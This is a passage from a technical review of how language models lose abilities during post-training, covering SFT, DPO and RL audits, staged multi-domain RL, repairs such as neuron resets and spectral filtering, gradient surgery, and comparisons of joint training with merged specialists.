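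Mathematics and logic improved most. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba built on Qwen 2.5 32B, gained 54.8% of the free-form mathematics problems and lost 1.1%. In logic it gained 11.8% and lost 2.8%. The averages in the table do not seem to include the free-form problems, so they understate the gains from reasoning training. But the test conditions favoured the post-trained models. On MMLU, the base models saw worked examples but had to answer without writing out their reasoning, while the post-trained models could reason step by step. Harmon attributes much of the gain to better elicitation.

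The losses were largest in the groups labelled "culture" and "knowledge". Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3% of its answers on culture during instruction tuning and gained 3.9%. This is weak evidence that models lose cultural knowledge in general. The culture group has only two tests, one about sports and one about film recommendations, and the knowledge group includes counting objects and understanding short stories. Harmon also grouped tests partly by how similarly their scores had changed, which sharpens the contrasts between groups.

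Results varied most when developers trained an instruction-tuned model on a lot of reasoning data. OpenThinker2 32B lost 2.9% and gained 5.3%, while a seven-billion-parameter model from Nvidia's Nemotron Code Reasoning series lost 17.7% and gained 6.7%. Harmon's best explanation is the breadth of the data, since models trained on code or mathematics alone forgot more than those trained on a mixture. Part of the loss came from answer format, because some code models put the answer inside a Python program or gave a number when the answer should have been a letter. Using another language model to extract the answers corrected some outliers but did not change the overall pattern.

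As in the controlled experiments, how far training moved a model's weights was a poor guide to how much the model lost. Two of the OpenThinker models started from the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first version's weights moved by 1.8% of their original size, and it lost 12.6% of its answers and gained 7.7%. The third version's weights moved by just over 20%, but it lost only 8.4% and gained 9.7%.

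Harmon found no systematic difference between SFT and RL, whereas RL forgot less in other experiments. The audit compares finished models that differ in starting point, subject and amount of data as well as in method, and those differences could easily hide an advantage that RL has on identical data. The developers had also chosen their own settings, and well-tuned SFT forgets much less than badly tuned SFT.

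### Habits that knowledge tests miss

A model can keep its knowledge after further training but get worse in other ways. After Thede and colleagues trained Qwen 3 Next 80B on legal data, its score rose by 0.4% on a hard knowledge test and by 0.7% on IFEval, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%.

Thede and colleagues' test suite, CapTrack, combines 28 benchmarks. These test knowledge and reasoning, as well as whether a model can handle reworded questions, keep to earlier instructions when the user asks a follow-up, produce a required file format, call tools correctly and cite the right source. CapTrack also measures habits, such as answer length and how often the model refuses. Thede and colleagues used it on seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, which they trained further on legal or medical data.

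The study compared SFT with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. It makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, measured against the starting model's probabilities, and needs no separate reward model. The SFT data contained 60,000 examples and the DPO data 126,000 pairs, roughly half of them from the new domain.

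The next table gives changes after SFT on the legal data, as percentages of the starting model's score.

| Ability or habit | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | −3.4 | −35.8 | −39.3 |
| Use of lists, tables and emojis | −6.9 | −41.3 | −46.5 |
| Coverage of the expected points | −0.9 | −14.1 | −18.5 |
| Following instructions | −2.1 | −13.5 | −2.9 |

Performance in other languages fell by as much as 29.4% in the Llama models. Consistency across turns of a conversation fell by 16.6% for Llama and 10.2% for Gemma. Knowledge and basic skills fell by 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma, mostly because of declines in mathematics and code.

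Not all of these changes are harmful. Thede and colleagues say that harm depends on how the model is used, and a law firm may prefer shorter answers with fewer emojis. In one especially questionable test, they cut the last 100 tokens from long prompts, which removed the question, and counted how often the model attempted a response instead of refusing. That rate fell by 54.9% for Gemma after SFT, but refusing can be reasonable when the question is missing. Reporting changes as percentages also makes high-scoring models look more stable, because a five-point loss is 10% of a score of 50 but about 6% of a score of 80.

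In a comparison with matched training conditions, scores fell by 2.7% on average after DPO and by 12.7% after SFT. They fell by about 4% after GRPO, which was tested on three medium-sized models.

The evidence is mixed on whether SFT taught the new domain better, which might have justified its larger losses. On a broad set of legal tasks, DPO improved five of the seven models more than SFT did. On classifying causal claims in medical papers, SFT did better for all seven. When another language model compared answers to patients' questions, Llama 8B beat its starting version only 8.9% of the time after SFT, compared with 88.5% after DPO. However, DPO's training data contained preferences of this kind.

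Thede and colleagues also used fixed training settings for all the models. Retuning removed most of the SFT forgetting in Joshi and colleagues' experiments, so some of the 12.7% may come from the settings.

### What the remedies achieved

Running DPO after SFT was the most effective step. For Llama, the drop in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and coverage of the expected points rose from 14.1% below the starting model to 4.8% above it. Thede and colleagues warn that a recovered score may not mean the behaviour has recovered, since a model could also cover more points by padding its answers.

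Changing the data helped much less. The researchers replaced the legal mixture with an equally large sample of the general-purpose data behind Tülu 3, and separately removed the general examples from the legal mixture. Each change improved some abilities and worsened others. These tests are stronger evidence than Harmon's comparison of narrow and broad training, because the model and method stayed the same. But they are a weak test of replay (mixing a model's earlier training data into later training), because Alibaba, Google and Meta have not published the data they used to post-train these models, so the general examples were only a substitute.

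Lower learning rates, model merging, and LoRA with fewer trainable parameters all preserved more of the old abilities, but the models learned less law. None of these remedies protected only the abilities most at risk.

### Whether larger models forget less

In 2022 Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer reported that larger pretrained networks forgot less. According to *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024), resistance to forgetting also increased with the amount of pretraining data. Larger networks may forget less because they represent different inputs in more nearly perpendicular directions, so a change for one disturbs another less, an explanation that *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) attributes to Ramasesh and colleagues. But the networks Ramasesh and colleagues studied had at most about 100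 million parameters, and Luo and colleagues later found that larger models forgot more among language models with one to seven billion parameters.

Thede and colleagues grouped their models into small (4 billion parameters), medium (8 to 14 billion) and large (70 to 80 billion). For most abilities, size did not predict how much the models lost, though smaller models lost more of their ability to cite the right source. But each group mixes model families, and the large group has no Gemma model, so differences between families could hide an effect of size.

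Harmon's results allow comparisons within the Qwen 2.5 family. Small models answer fewer questions correctly before training, so they have fewer correct answers to lose. The percentages in brackets therefore give the loss as a fraction of the share of questions the model answered correctly before training, again after correcting for guessing.

| Training | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
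| Instruction tuning | 8.5 (17%) | 8.2 (14%) | 8.0 (11%) | 6.7 (9%) |
| Instruction tuning of the code model | 13.0 (27%) | 10.9 (19%) | 8.9 (13%) | 8.4 (12%) |
| Further pretraining on code | 6.8 (13%) | 7.6 (13%) | 8.0 (11%) | 6.4 (9%) |
| Reasoning training on little data (s1.1) | – | 7.7 (12%) | 5.3 (7%) | 3.9 (5%) |

Measured this way, the 32-billion-parameter models lost a clearly smaller share of what they knew. Size itself may not be what protected them, since a small set of training examples may disturb a large network less. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) supports this reading with experiments on Pythia, a family of open research models. Loss on old text rose by 3.1 in a model of 160 million parameters and by 0.10 in one of 12 billion, but the larger models had seen fewer training tokens per parameter. With longer training, the larger models forgot too, and the paper concludes that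 size only delays forgetting. The trade-off that Shenfeld and colleagues found under SFT was also no weaker in their larger models.

### Whether longer pretraining makes a model easier to damage

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that more pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning even though it improves the base model, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining. They took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, saved at different points in its pretraining, and trained each to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was about 3% worse at following instructions, and 2% worse on a science test, than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

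To find out why, they pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. Longer pretraining also improved the base model, but past a certain point the extra damage outweighed that improvement. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

Their mathematical account uses a simple linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Each feature improves the predictions but also adds a direction in which noise can do harm. For noise of variance $\gamma^2$ and a network of width $d$, learning one more feature of strength $\sigma$ makes the disturbed network worse once

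$$\sigma<2d\gamma^2.$$

Late in training only weak features remain, so more pretraining eventually does more harm than good. Larger disturbances bring that point forward.

Springer and colleagues saw no overtraining in seven-billion-parameter models at up to 3 trillion tokens, but those models may not have trained for long enough to show it. OLMo-1B began to degrade at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, and 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for the larger models. The researchers also chose each learning rate for the best result on the new task, which tends to miss the settings that preserve old abilities. Lower rates could delay the damage, though the models sometimes learned less as a result.

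Two replies from 2026 attribute much of the loss to how developers pretrain. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) measured how sharply the outputs of several open models changed when they disturbed the weights. In SmolLM3-3B, whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining, this sensitivity was flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply, and forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Springer and colleagues had lowered the rate to zero in all their small models and still found that longer training increased sensitivity. The two findings may be compatible, because a longer run on the same kind of schedule also spends more steps at low rates.

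Rofin and colleagues also explain why a high learning rate does more harm during fine-tuning. The drift in the model's internal representations grows in proportion to the step size, but the improvement on the new data grows more slowly. A model trained with large steps has therefore drifted further by the time it has learned the same amount as one trained with small steps.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tried to prevent the fragility. Their method, sharpness-aware minimisation, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours regions where the loss has low curvature, so later changes to the weights do less harm. In a model with 60 million parameters, fine-tuning on code raised the loss on general text by 0.1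 instead of 0.5, for the same loss on code. Models pretrained this way kept getting more robust with longer pretraining, up to the longest runs tested. On OLMo-2-1B, using the method only for the last 50 billion tokens, after 4 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining, reduced forgetting from later mathematics training by 31%. A higher peak learning rate and a shorter final decay also helped the small models, even where they made the base model slightly worse. At least at these sizes, the fragility depends on the pretraining method, not only on the number of tokens.

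### How far the results apply to frontier models

This kind of audit needs a version of the model from before the training being tested. The companies behind Claude, GPT and Gemini do not publish those versions of their leading models, so outsiders cannot measure which abilities the models lost at each stage of training. The largest model in the two audits has 80 billion parameters, and all the models date from 2024 or 2025.

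Harmon's nine instruction-tuned models are the closest parallel to a frontier developer's post-training, because Alibaba and Meta had post-trained their own base models. Losses ranged from 6.7% to 13.0%, with gains of similar size. In CapTrack, by contrast, an outsider retrains a finished model without the data that shaped its behaviour. A frontier developer has that data and can test many intermediate versions, so CapTrack's figures for SFT probably overstate the losses such a developer would see.

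Other differences could make the audits too optimistic. Developers release models that passed their own tests, so a badly damaged model may never become public. Frontier developers also use far more RL than most of the models here received, and Harmon's least predictable results came from heavy training on top of an instruction-tuned model. A developer could answer the question for its own models, without releasing any weights, by publishing how many test questions they stopped and started answering correctly after each stage of training.

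## Training on mathematics, code, question answering and writing in turn

Ding and colleagues used RL to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a four-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba, on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. They tested the model after every stage because comparing only the finished model with the original can show that abilities were lost, but not which stage caused the loss.

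Every stage used 5,120 examples, the same learning rate and GRPO without a KL penalty, and only the rewards differed. For mathematics problems and graduate-level exam questions, the reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. For code, it was the fraction of tests the program passed. For writing, a much larger Qwen model compared the answer with a reference text and gave 1 if the answer was better, 0.5 if the two were comparable and 0 if it was worse.

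| Model | Mathematics | Code | Question answering | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.19 | 29.57 | 60.64 | 82.44 |
| After code | 59.63 | 52.67 | 60.89 | 82.40 |
| After mathematics | 66.49 | 50.69 | 60.52 | 81.44 |
| After question answering | 59.90 | 50.99 | 62.34 | 81.79 |
| After writing | 57.66 | 50.47 | 62.34 | 86.52 |

The mathematics score averages five sets of competition problems, and the model got worse on all five in both of the last two stages, so the fall of nearly nine points is unlikely to be noise. Changes of about a point in the other columns may be, because Ding and colleagues ran the sequence only once.

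Even so, the model's mathematics score finished 14 points higher than it started. Code training alone had raised it by 16 points, and the last two stages erased a little over a third of the combined gain from code and mathematics training.

Training on question answering can also improve mathematics. When the researchers trained a fresh copy of the model on question answering alone, its mathematics score rose from 43.19 to 55.31. This copy was weak at mathematics, whereas the model that the same data hurt was already strong at it. The result fits a finding in *Boosting Multi-Domain Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models through Evolving Interactions between Samples*, which used gradients to estimate how training on one example affects the loss on another. Those effects changed during training, so whether two examples conflict depends on more than their subject matter.

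The order mattered too. Another copy, trained on question answering first and mathematics second, scored 65.33 in mathematics and 63.00 in question answering. Copies trained on only one of the two scored 66.84 and 63.31, respectively. A model with four billion parameters can therefore do both nearly as well as models trained on just one, and the loss in the main sequence came from the training procedure. The stopping rule may have contributed, because at each stage the researchers kept the version with the best validation score on the current domain, regardless of its performance on earlier ones. Joshi and colleagues showed how much damage can go unnoticed in SFT when versions are selected this way.

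### How training on exam questions damaged mathematics

In a separate run on all four domains at once, the whole-model gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed nearly perpendicular throughout, which is evidence against the obvious explanation, gradient interference. Ding and colleagues did find some consistent conflict and some consistent agreement within individual parts of the network, but these local values were small and largely cancelled in the total.

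The weight changes were also small. In copies trained on a single domain, between 77% and 89% of the weights changed by less than one ten-millionth. To see whether training on different domains changed the same parts of the network, the researchers compared neurons, the intermediate units in each layer's feed-forward block, each with its own incoming and outgoing weights. For every layer and domain, they listed the 10% of neurons that had changed most. They then measured the overlap between two domains' lists by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on either. The average was below 0.19 for every pair of domains, which means that two lists shared less than a third of their neurons on average. This overlap is low, though two random lists would share only about a tenth.

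The model did use many of the same neurons across domains. The researchers made a second set of lists, of the 10% of neurons that were most active while the model answered questions in each domain. The overlap between mathematics and question answering was 0.515, meaning about two thirds of the neurons on one list were also on the other. Writing overlapped least with the other domains, at 0.26 to 0.30. Training on question answering can therefore affect mathematics by heavily changing neurons that mathematics training barely changed but that the model still uses for mathematics problems.

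When two tasks share neurons, the sharing can help or harm, depending on the direction of the edits. Suppose mathematics training changes two weights of a neuron by (0.3, 0.1), and question answering training then changes them by (−0.2, 0.1). The second edit undoes two thirds of the change to the first weight and doubles the change to the second. The cosine between the edits is −0.71, so overall they oppose each other. If both edits had pointed the same way, the later training would have reinforced the earlier training.

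In the neurons that training on code and training on mathematics had both changed heavily, the two sets of changes were mostly in the same direction at every depth of the network, which fits the large gain in mathematics from code training. For mathematics and question answering, the changes were in opposite directions in layers 3 to 6 and in the same direction in layers 14 to 21. Four domains give only six pairs to compare, so the match between these patterns and the test scores could be a coincidence, and changing the weights directly is a better test.

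### Two ways of getting mathematics back

Ding and colleagues first tried a simple remedy, training the final model on mathematics problems again for 135 steps. Its mathematics score rose from 57.66 to 66.04. Code and question answering improved slightly, and writing fell by about half a point to 85.96. When they retrained on code after the mathematics stage, a short period of retraining reduced mathematics performance only a little, but a longer one reduced it noticeably.

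They also repaired the model without training it further. They scored each neuron by how active it was in both domains, how much training on question answering had changed it, and how far that change opposed the one from mathematics. They then reset the highest-scoring neurons to their values from before the question-answering stage.

| Neurons and attention units reset | Mathematics | Share of the drop recovered | Change in question answering |
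|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.90 | 0% | 0 |
| 1.3%, at random | 59.49 | −6.3% | +0.01 |
| 1.3%, by the combined score | 61.25 | 20.4% | −0.06 |
| 9.8%, including attention | 63.68 | 57.4% | −0.13 |

Resetting about a tenth of these units restored more than half of the mathematical ability lost during the question-answering stage, and question answering barely changed. Most of the loss was therefore unnecessary for learning the new skill.

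It is less clear whether the direction of the edits matters. Leaving it out of the score halved the recovery at the smaller budget, to 9.6%. But ranking neurons by activity alone recovered the full 20.4% when the number reset in each layer was the same as under the combined score. Choosing the right layers may therefore matter as much as choosing the right neurons. The random reset also changed the mathematics score by 0.4 points, so half-point differences between selection rules don't mean much.

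Curvature, the second term of the loss formula given earlier, may help explain why small edits could do this much harm. At the end of the mathematics stage, the curvature of the mathematics loss along the edits in the 9.8% reset was 4.5 to 7.4 times that along random directions. By the end of the question-answering stage, the curvature along these edits had turned negative, so the earlier measurement shows that the model was fragile when the new stage began but doesn't explain the whole fall.

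Ding and colleagues also ran a shorter version of the sequence on Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model from Microsoft. Training on question answering lowered its mathematics score from 48.14 to 47.56, and a 45-step refresh raised it to 48.76. The score moved in the same direction as in the longer sequence, but a drop of 0.6 points in a single run is hardly evidence of forgetting.

### Whether a lost ability is still in the weights

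Neither repair shows that the model had kept its mathematical ability. A refresh on mathematics problems can teach the skill again, and a reset copies old values from a saved model. The speed of relearning is some evidence that the ability remained, but the refresh was only modestly faster than the first training. The original mathematics stage raised the score by 6.9 points in 180 steps, and the refresh raised it by 8.4 points in 135 steps.

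A cleaner test uses knowledge that the model could not relearn from the repair itself. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new ones. Within 150 steps of that last stage, its accuracy on questions about the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

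To test whether the model still had the facts, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. One invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. The model scored nearly 100% at the point where its ordinary accuracy had collapsed, and still 96% at the end of training on the new people. It had kept the facts but no longer used them to answer questions, which the researchers call spurious forgetting.

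They traced the collapse to the first 150 steps of the later training. The weight changes in those steps lay along much the same directions as those from the original question-answering training and seemed to undo them. Accuracy on the old task recovered when they mixed some of the old questions into the later training. Without old data, accuracy was harder to preserve, even though the facts were intact. The best remedy they tried was freezing the lowest layers, which left accuracy on the old task at 44% instead of 11%. The other methods reached at most 22%.

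A model sometimes partly recovers what it has forgotten without being retrained on it. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then trained it on new people whose facts overlapped only with those in B. Recall of A collapsed, then partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, even though A never reappeared in training. It later slowly declined again.

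Palit and colleagues reproduced this in a two-layer network simple enough to analyse. Each fact has a key, a vector that stands for its subject:

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i.$$

The vector $\mu$ is common to all subjects, $e_i$ belongs to one of them, and $\alpha$ sets how much they share. At the start of training on new facts, the network's internal representation $h_a$ of an old fact moves at approximately the rate

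$$\dot h_a=-\alpha\,\bar\delta_B,$$

where $\bar\delta_B$ is the average gradient of the loss with respect to the representations of the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact it is. All the old representations therefore move together and keep their positions relative to one another, but the output now favours the kind of answer that the new facts have, and the answers in A lose out. The network also has a normalisation layer, which fixes the overall size of each representation, so a large common shift leaves little room for what distinguishes one fact from another. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift gets in their way too, and training withdraws it.

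Smaller changes to individual facts don't cancel in this way, but accumulate and cause the slow decline at the end. A drop in accuracy can therefore reflect both facts that are hidden and facts that are erased. Subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse in a transformer trained on the biographies, and removing one direction from each weight update restored recall of old facts in a pretrained language model.

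Competition mathematics may not behave like a list of facts. In the sequence that Ding and colleagues ran, mathematics performance fell a little further as training moved on, rather than recovering.

### Repairing a fine-tuned model without training it

Abilities other than factual recall can also collapse and then recover. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned two models of three to four billion parameters separately on each of seven tasks, then gave the resulting 14 models nine unrelated tests. Thirteen of the 14 lost three points or more on at least one test. The worst case was a Qwen model trained on medical exam questions, whose score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 93.0% to 1.1%.

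Their repair uses singular value decomposition to split the change in each weight matrix during fine-tuning into simple patterns of decreasing strength, then discards the weak ones. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median strength. They assume that the few strong patterns carry the new skill and that the many weak ones are noise from training on small batches.

On average, the repaired models recovered 81% of the lost points on the damaged tests and kept 97% of their accuracy on the task they had been trained for. Fine-tuning had also raised 55 scores on unrelated tests, and the repair preserved 73% of those gains. The repair brought the medical model's school mathematics score back to about 82%.

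The discarded patterns may not have been noise. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning reversed 76% of the damage, and in the worst case it reversed slightly more than the new method did. But averaging kept only 56% of the accidental gains, while the new method, which is more selective, kept more. Huang and colleagues also recovered general ability by scaling back a finished update, so much of the recovery may come from making the change smaller, however that is done.

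A filter can mostly reverse the fall from 93.0% to 1.1%, so the fall cannot have been necessary for learning medicine. Both repairs need the original weights, so they don't show whether the damaged model still contained its school mathematics. Training on multiple-choice medical questions may have led the model to stop working through problems, which would be closer to the loss of habit that Zheng and colleagues describe than to erasure.

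### A study in which reinforcement learning in stages did no harm

*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* reports almost the opposite of the sequence above. Its main experiments use a model of 1.5 billion parameters that DeepSeek had made from a Qwen model by training it on the written reasoning of its much larger R1. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* trains this model on mathematics, science, code and logic puzzles, one after another, by SFT and by RL. These are the scores after all four stages with LoRA adapters:

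| Model | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| SFT in stages | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| RL in stages | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

The logic score fell from 31% to 9% after SFT on mathematics, science, code and logic, in that order. Logic came last, so no later stage could have erased what the model learned from it. SFT on logic alone raised the score to 35%, while SFT on science alone cut it to 10%. The earlier stages seem to have left the model unable to learn the puzzles in the final stage, which would make the drop as much a failure to learn as forgetting.

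The SFT runs used a single learning rate, and their training answers came from stronger models. Retuning removed most of the SFT damage in experiments by Joshi and colleagues, so these results may reflect this particular training setup more than SFT itself. Mixing the four SFT datasets, without changing the method, raised the logic score to 34%.

The study offers a geometric explanation for RL's success. The average SFT run moved the weights by a distance of 7.4, and the average RL run by about 0.03. The cosine between the weight changes for two different tasks had a magnitude of around 0.1 or higher for SFT and around 0.00001 for RL. Part of the reason is GRPO's baseline, which makes the scores for each prompt's answers add up to zero. Any gradient the answers share then cancels, so only their differences affect the update. If $V_i$ measures how much the gradients vary among answers within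 task $i$, the expected inner product between the updates for tasks $i$ and $j$ is at most $V_iV_j$. The corresponding limit for SFT is $M_iM_j$, where $M_i$ measures the full size of the gradients.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Ding and colleagues also used GRPO and found nearly perpendicular gradients, yet mathematics scores still fell by nine points. A small inner product limits the first term of the loss formula but not the curvature term.

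The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* compares the final model with the one before training. By that standard, the sequence of Ding and colleagues also succeeded, since all four scores ended higher than they began. The results still differ when each final model is compared with a specialist, a copy trained by RL on one domain only. The four-billion-parameter model ended 9.2 points below its mathematics specialist. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, with all its weights trained, ended 0.4 points above its mathematics specialist.

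Adapters don't explain this, because training all the weights produced the same pattern as training with LoRA. Small model size doesn't explain it either, since RL in stages also worked on a seven-billion-parameter model. The learning rate can't be the reason, because it was three times higher in the study that found no harm.

The amount each model learned is a more plausible explanation. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, RL on mathematics raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by about six points, from 26.9% to 32.7%, and the four-billion-parameter model's by about 25, from 42.5% to 67.7%, so the smaller model had less to lose. The smaller model also trained only on reasoning with checkable answers, whereas the larger one went on to exam questions from across the academic disciplines and then to creative writing. Neither study changed one of these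 factors while holding the rest fixed, so the cause is still unknown.

The order of training probably matters. *When Domains Interact* (2026) used GRPO to train on science, mathematics and logic in different sequences. The best order gave an average accuracy of 70% and the worst 56%. A finding that RL in stages is harmless or harmful may therefore depend on the order the researchers chose.

Order matters partly because early training can restrict what a model learns later. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics and general conversation, in both orders. The model trained on mathematics first finished 9.6 points below a conversation specialist on conversation, while the one trained on conversation first finished only 1.3 points below a mathematics specialist on mathematics. RL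 can only reinforce differences among the answers a model produces. Mathematics training made those answers less varied, and conversation training made them more varied. But later mathematics training can also damage conversation ability. On Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the average conversation score to −0.1, compared with 31.0 for the opposite order, on a scale that allows negative scores.

### Gradient surgery and its successors

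If updates for different domains conflict, one can also change the updates. Yu and colleagues proposed this in 2020 for networks that learn several tasks at once, under the name gradient surgery. When the gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$ of two tasks have a negative inner product, the method replaces the first with

$$g_i'=g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\,g_j,$$

which is perpendicular to $g_j$. It treats $g_j$ in the same way and adds the two results.

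In the earlier example with two weights, this correction turned B = (−1, 2) into (−0.7, 2.1). Surgery also turns A = (3, 1) into (2.8, 1.4), so the combined gradient is (2.1, 3.5) instead of (2, 3). With a learning rate of 0.1, A's loss falls by 0.98 instead of 0.90, and B's by 0.49 instead of 0.40. Some of the improvement comes from the longer step. If both steps were the same length, surgery would reduce B's loss slightly more and A's slightly less than the uncorrected gradient would.

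Applying the rule to a whole language model can leave a strong conflict in one part of the network uncorrected because agreement elsewhere outweighs it. If the total is negative, the rule changes the gradient everywhere, including in parts that had no conflict. Cai and colleagues therefore applied the rule separately to each component, such as the attention or feed-forward block of a layer. They trained on mathematics and conversation together and averaged the results of eleven tests.

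| Training on mixed data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No surgery | 25.9 | 40.4 |
| Surgery on the whole model | 30.1 | 44.2 |
| Surgery on each component | 30.2 | 44.9 |

Surgery helped both models, but the older whole-model version produced nearly all of the gain. On the Qwen model, about two thirds of the improvement came from one test, AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. In this test, a language model judges answers to everyday requests. The modular version had a clearer advantage when Cai and colleagues added instruction following as a third domain. On Llama, it averaged 32.6, compared with 30.3 for whole-model surgery and 27.3 without surgery.

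Both versions compare gradients at the same point in training. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, questioned whether that comparison predicts damage. They repeatedly gave Qwen3-4B a mathematics update followed by a conversation update, using different prompts, and measured the harm to mathematics. Some pairs did considerable harm even though their gradients pointed in broadly the same direction. Across the runs, the correlation between gradient conflict and later damage was close to zero and in the opposite direction from the one expected.

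What did predict damage, moderately, was backtracking, in which one update lowers the probability of a token and the next raises it again. The correlation was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.69. Their method, OSOL, tries to limit this during training:

1. At each step it chooses one domain as the focus and gives it more weight than the others.
2. It finds the tokens in that domain's answers whose probability the previous update reduced.
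3. It adds a small penalty against raising those probabilities again, strongest where they had fallen furthest.

Lin and colleagues trained two larger Qwen models on mathematics, code, instruction following and conversation together. The table gives the average across the four domains as a percentage.

| Training | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 42.79 | 22.41 |
| GRPO | 43.00 | 35.11 |
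| GRPO with a small KL penalty | 43.12 | 37.00 |
| Modular gradient surgery | 45.60 | 32.66 |
| OSOL | 48.22 | 37.35 |

On the larger model, ordinary GRPO reduced the code score from 33.1% to 26.0% even though code was in the training data, whereas OSOL raised it to 45.3%. Instruction following ended slightly below its starting level with every method. On the smaller model, modular surgery did worse than GRPO with no correction, mainly because its code score fell to 8.8%. Also on that model, a plain KL penalty, which takes one line of code, came within half a point of OSOL. Gradient surgery is therefore not a dependable fix, and a developer might do nearly as well with a KL penalty.

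OSOL also relies on a weak signal. Given one token that is about to rebound and one that isn't, it ranks them correctly about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the smaller model, choosing a focus domain without the penalty already gave an average of 36.00. Keeping the penalty but weighting all domains equally gave 18.15, lower than the model's score before any RL.

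## Mixing all domains or merging separate specialists

When a model is trained on one domain after another, each stage can weaken the abilities it learned earlier. Developers can instead train on all the domains at once, drawing each batch from a mixture of prompts, or use RL to train a separate specialist for each domain and then combine the specialists into a single model. According to *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used mixed training, while those of GLM-4.5 trained specialists first. Controlled comparisons of the two approaches have produced conflicting results on whether mixing domains reduces performance.

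### A joint model that beat most of its specialists

*To Mix or To Merge* starts from Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model. The researchers first applied SFT on 14 million examples, then used GRPO to train five specialists for 400 steps each, in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and agent tasks (using software tools over several turns). They also trained a joint model for 1,000 steps on a mix of the five datasets. The "merged" model in their main results was distilled from all five specialists, not made by combining their weights.

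| Benchmark | After SFT | Specialist | Joint RL | Distilled from specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 51.30 | 70.42 | 73.39 | 74.48 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 55.92 | 65.00 | 63.21 | 63.31 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 52.00 | 58.86 | 56.57 | 58.86 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.68 | 53.79 | 53.62 | 55.18 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 38.44 | 59.52 | 61.22 | 59.18 |
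| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 50.05 | 59.14 | 60.74 | 61.37 |

The joint model beat the relevant specialist on six of nine benchmarks and trailed on GPQA-Diamond and both versions of LiveCodeBench. It trained on fewer prompts in each domain than the specialists did. If the mixture followed the sizes of the datasets, the joint model trained on about 32,000 mathematics prompts and 15,000 agent prompts, while the specialists in those domains each trained on 51,000. It would also have trained on only about 28,000 coding prompts, which may be why it trailed in coding.

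Some of what the specialists learned evidently carried over to other domains. RL on instruction following alone raised the AIME 2024 score from 56.0 to 67.8, and the mathematics specialist scored 58.46 on GPQA-Diamond, well above the science specialist. The joint model's near-tie with the science specialist on that test is therefore less impressive than it looks, because the mathematics specialist is the stronger one to compare it with.

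The lead on AIME 2025 also rests on very few problems. The test has 30, and each model attempted every problem 64 times. The joint model did better than the mathematics specialist on 12, worse on nine and equally well on nine. On four of the 12, its success rate was at least 20 percentage points higher than the specialist's, in one case 55% compared with 5%. Without those four problems, the joint model would have trailed by more than two points. Its lead of 3.5 points on AIME 2024 makes a fluke less likely, but the evidence for mutual benefit is weaker than the averages suggest.

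Joint training took 10,051 GPU hours. Training the five specialists took 15,779 and the distillation another 1,452, so joint training used 58.3% as much GPU time. When the researchers stopped each specialist after 200 steps, so that both approaches had 1,000 steps of RL in total, the merged model averaged 57.0 over the nine benchmarks and the joint model averaged 61.2.

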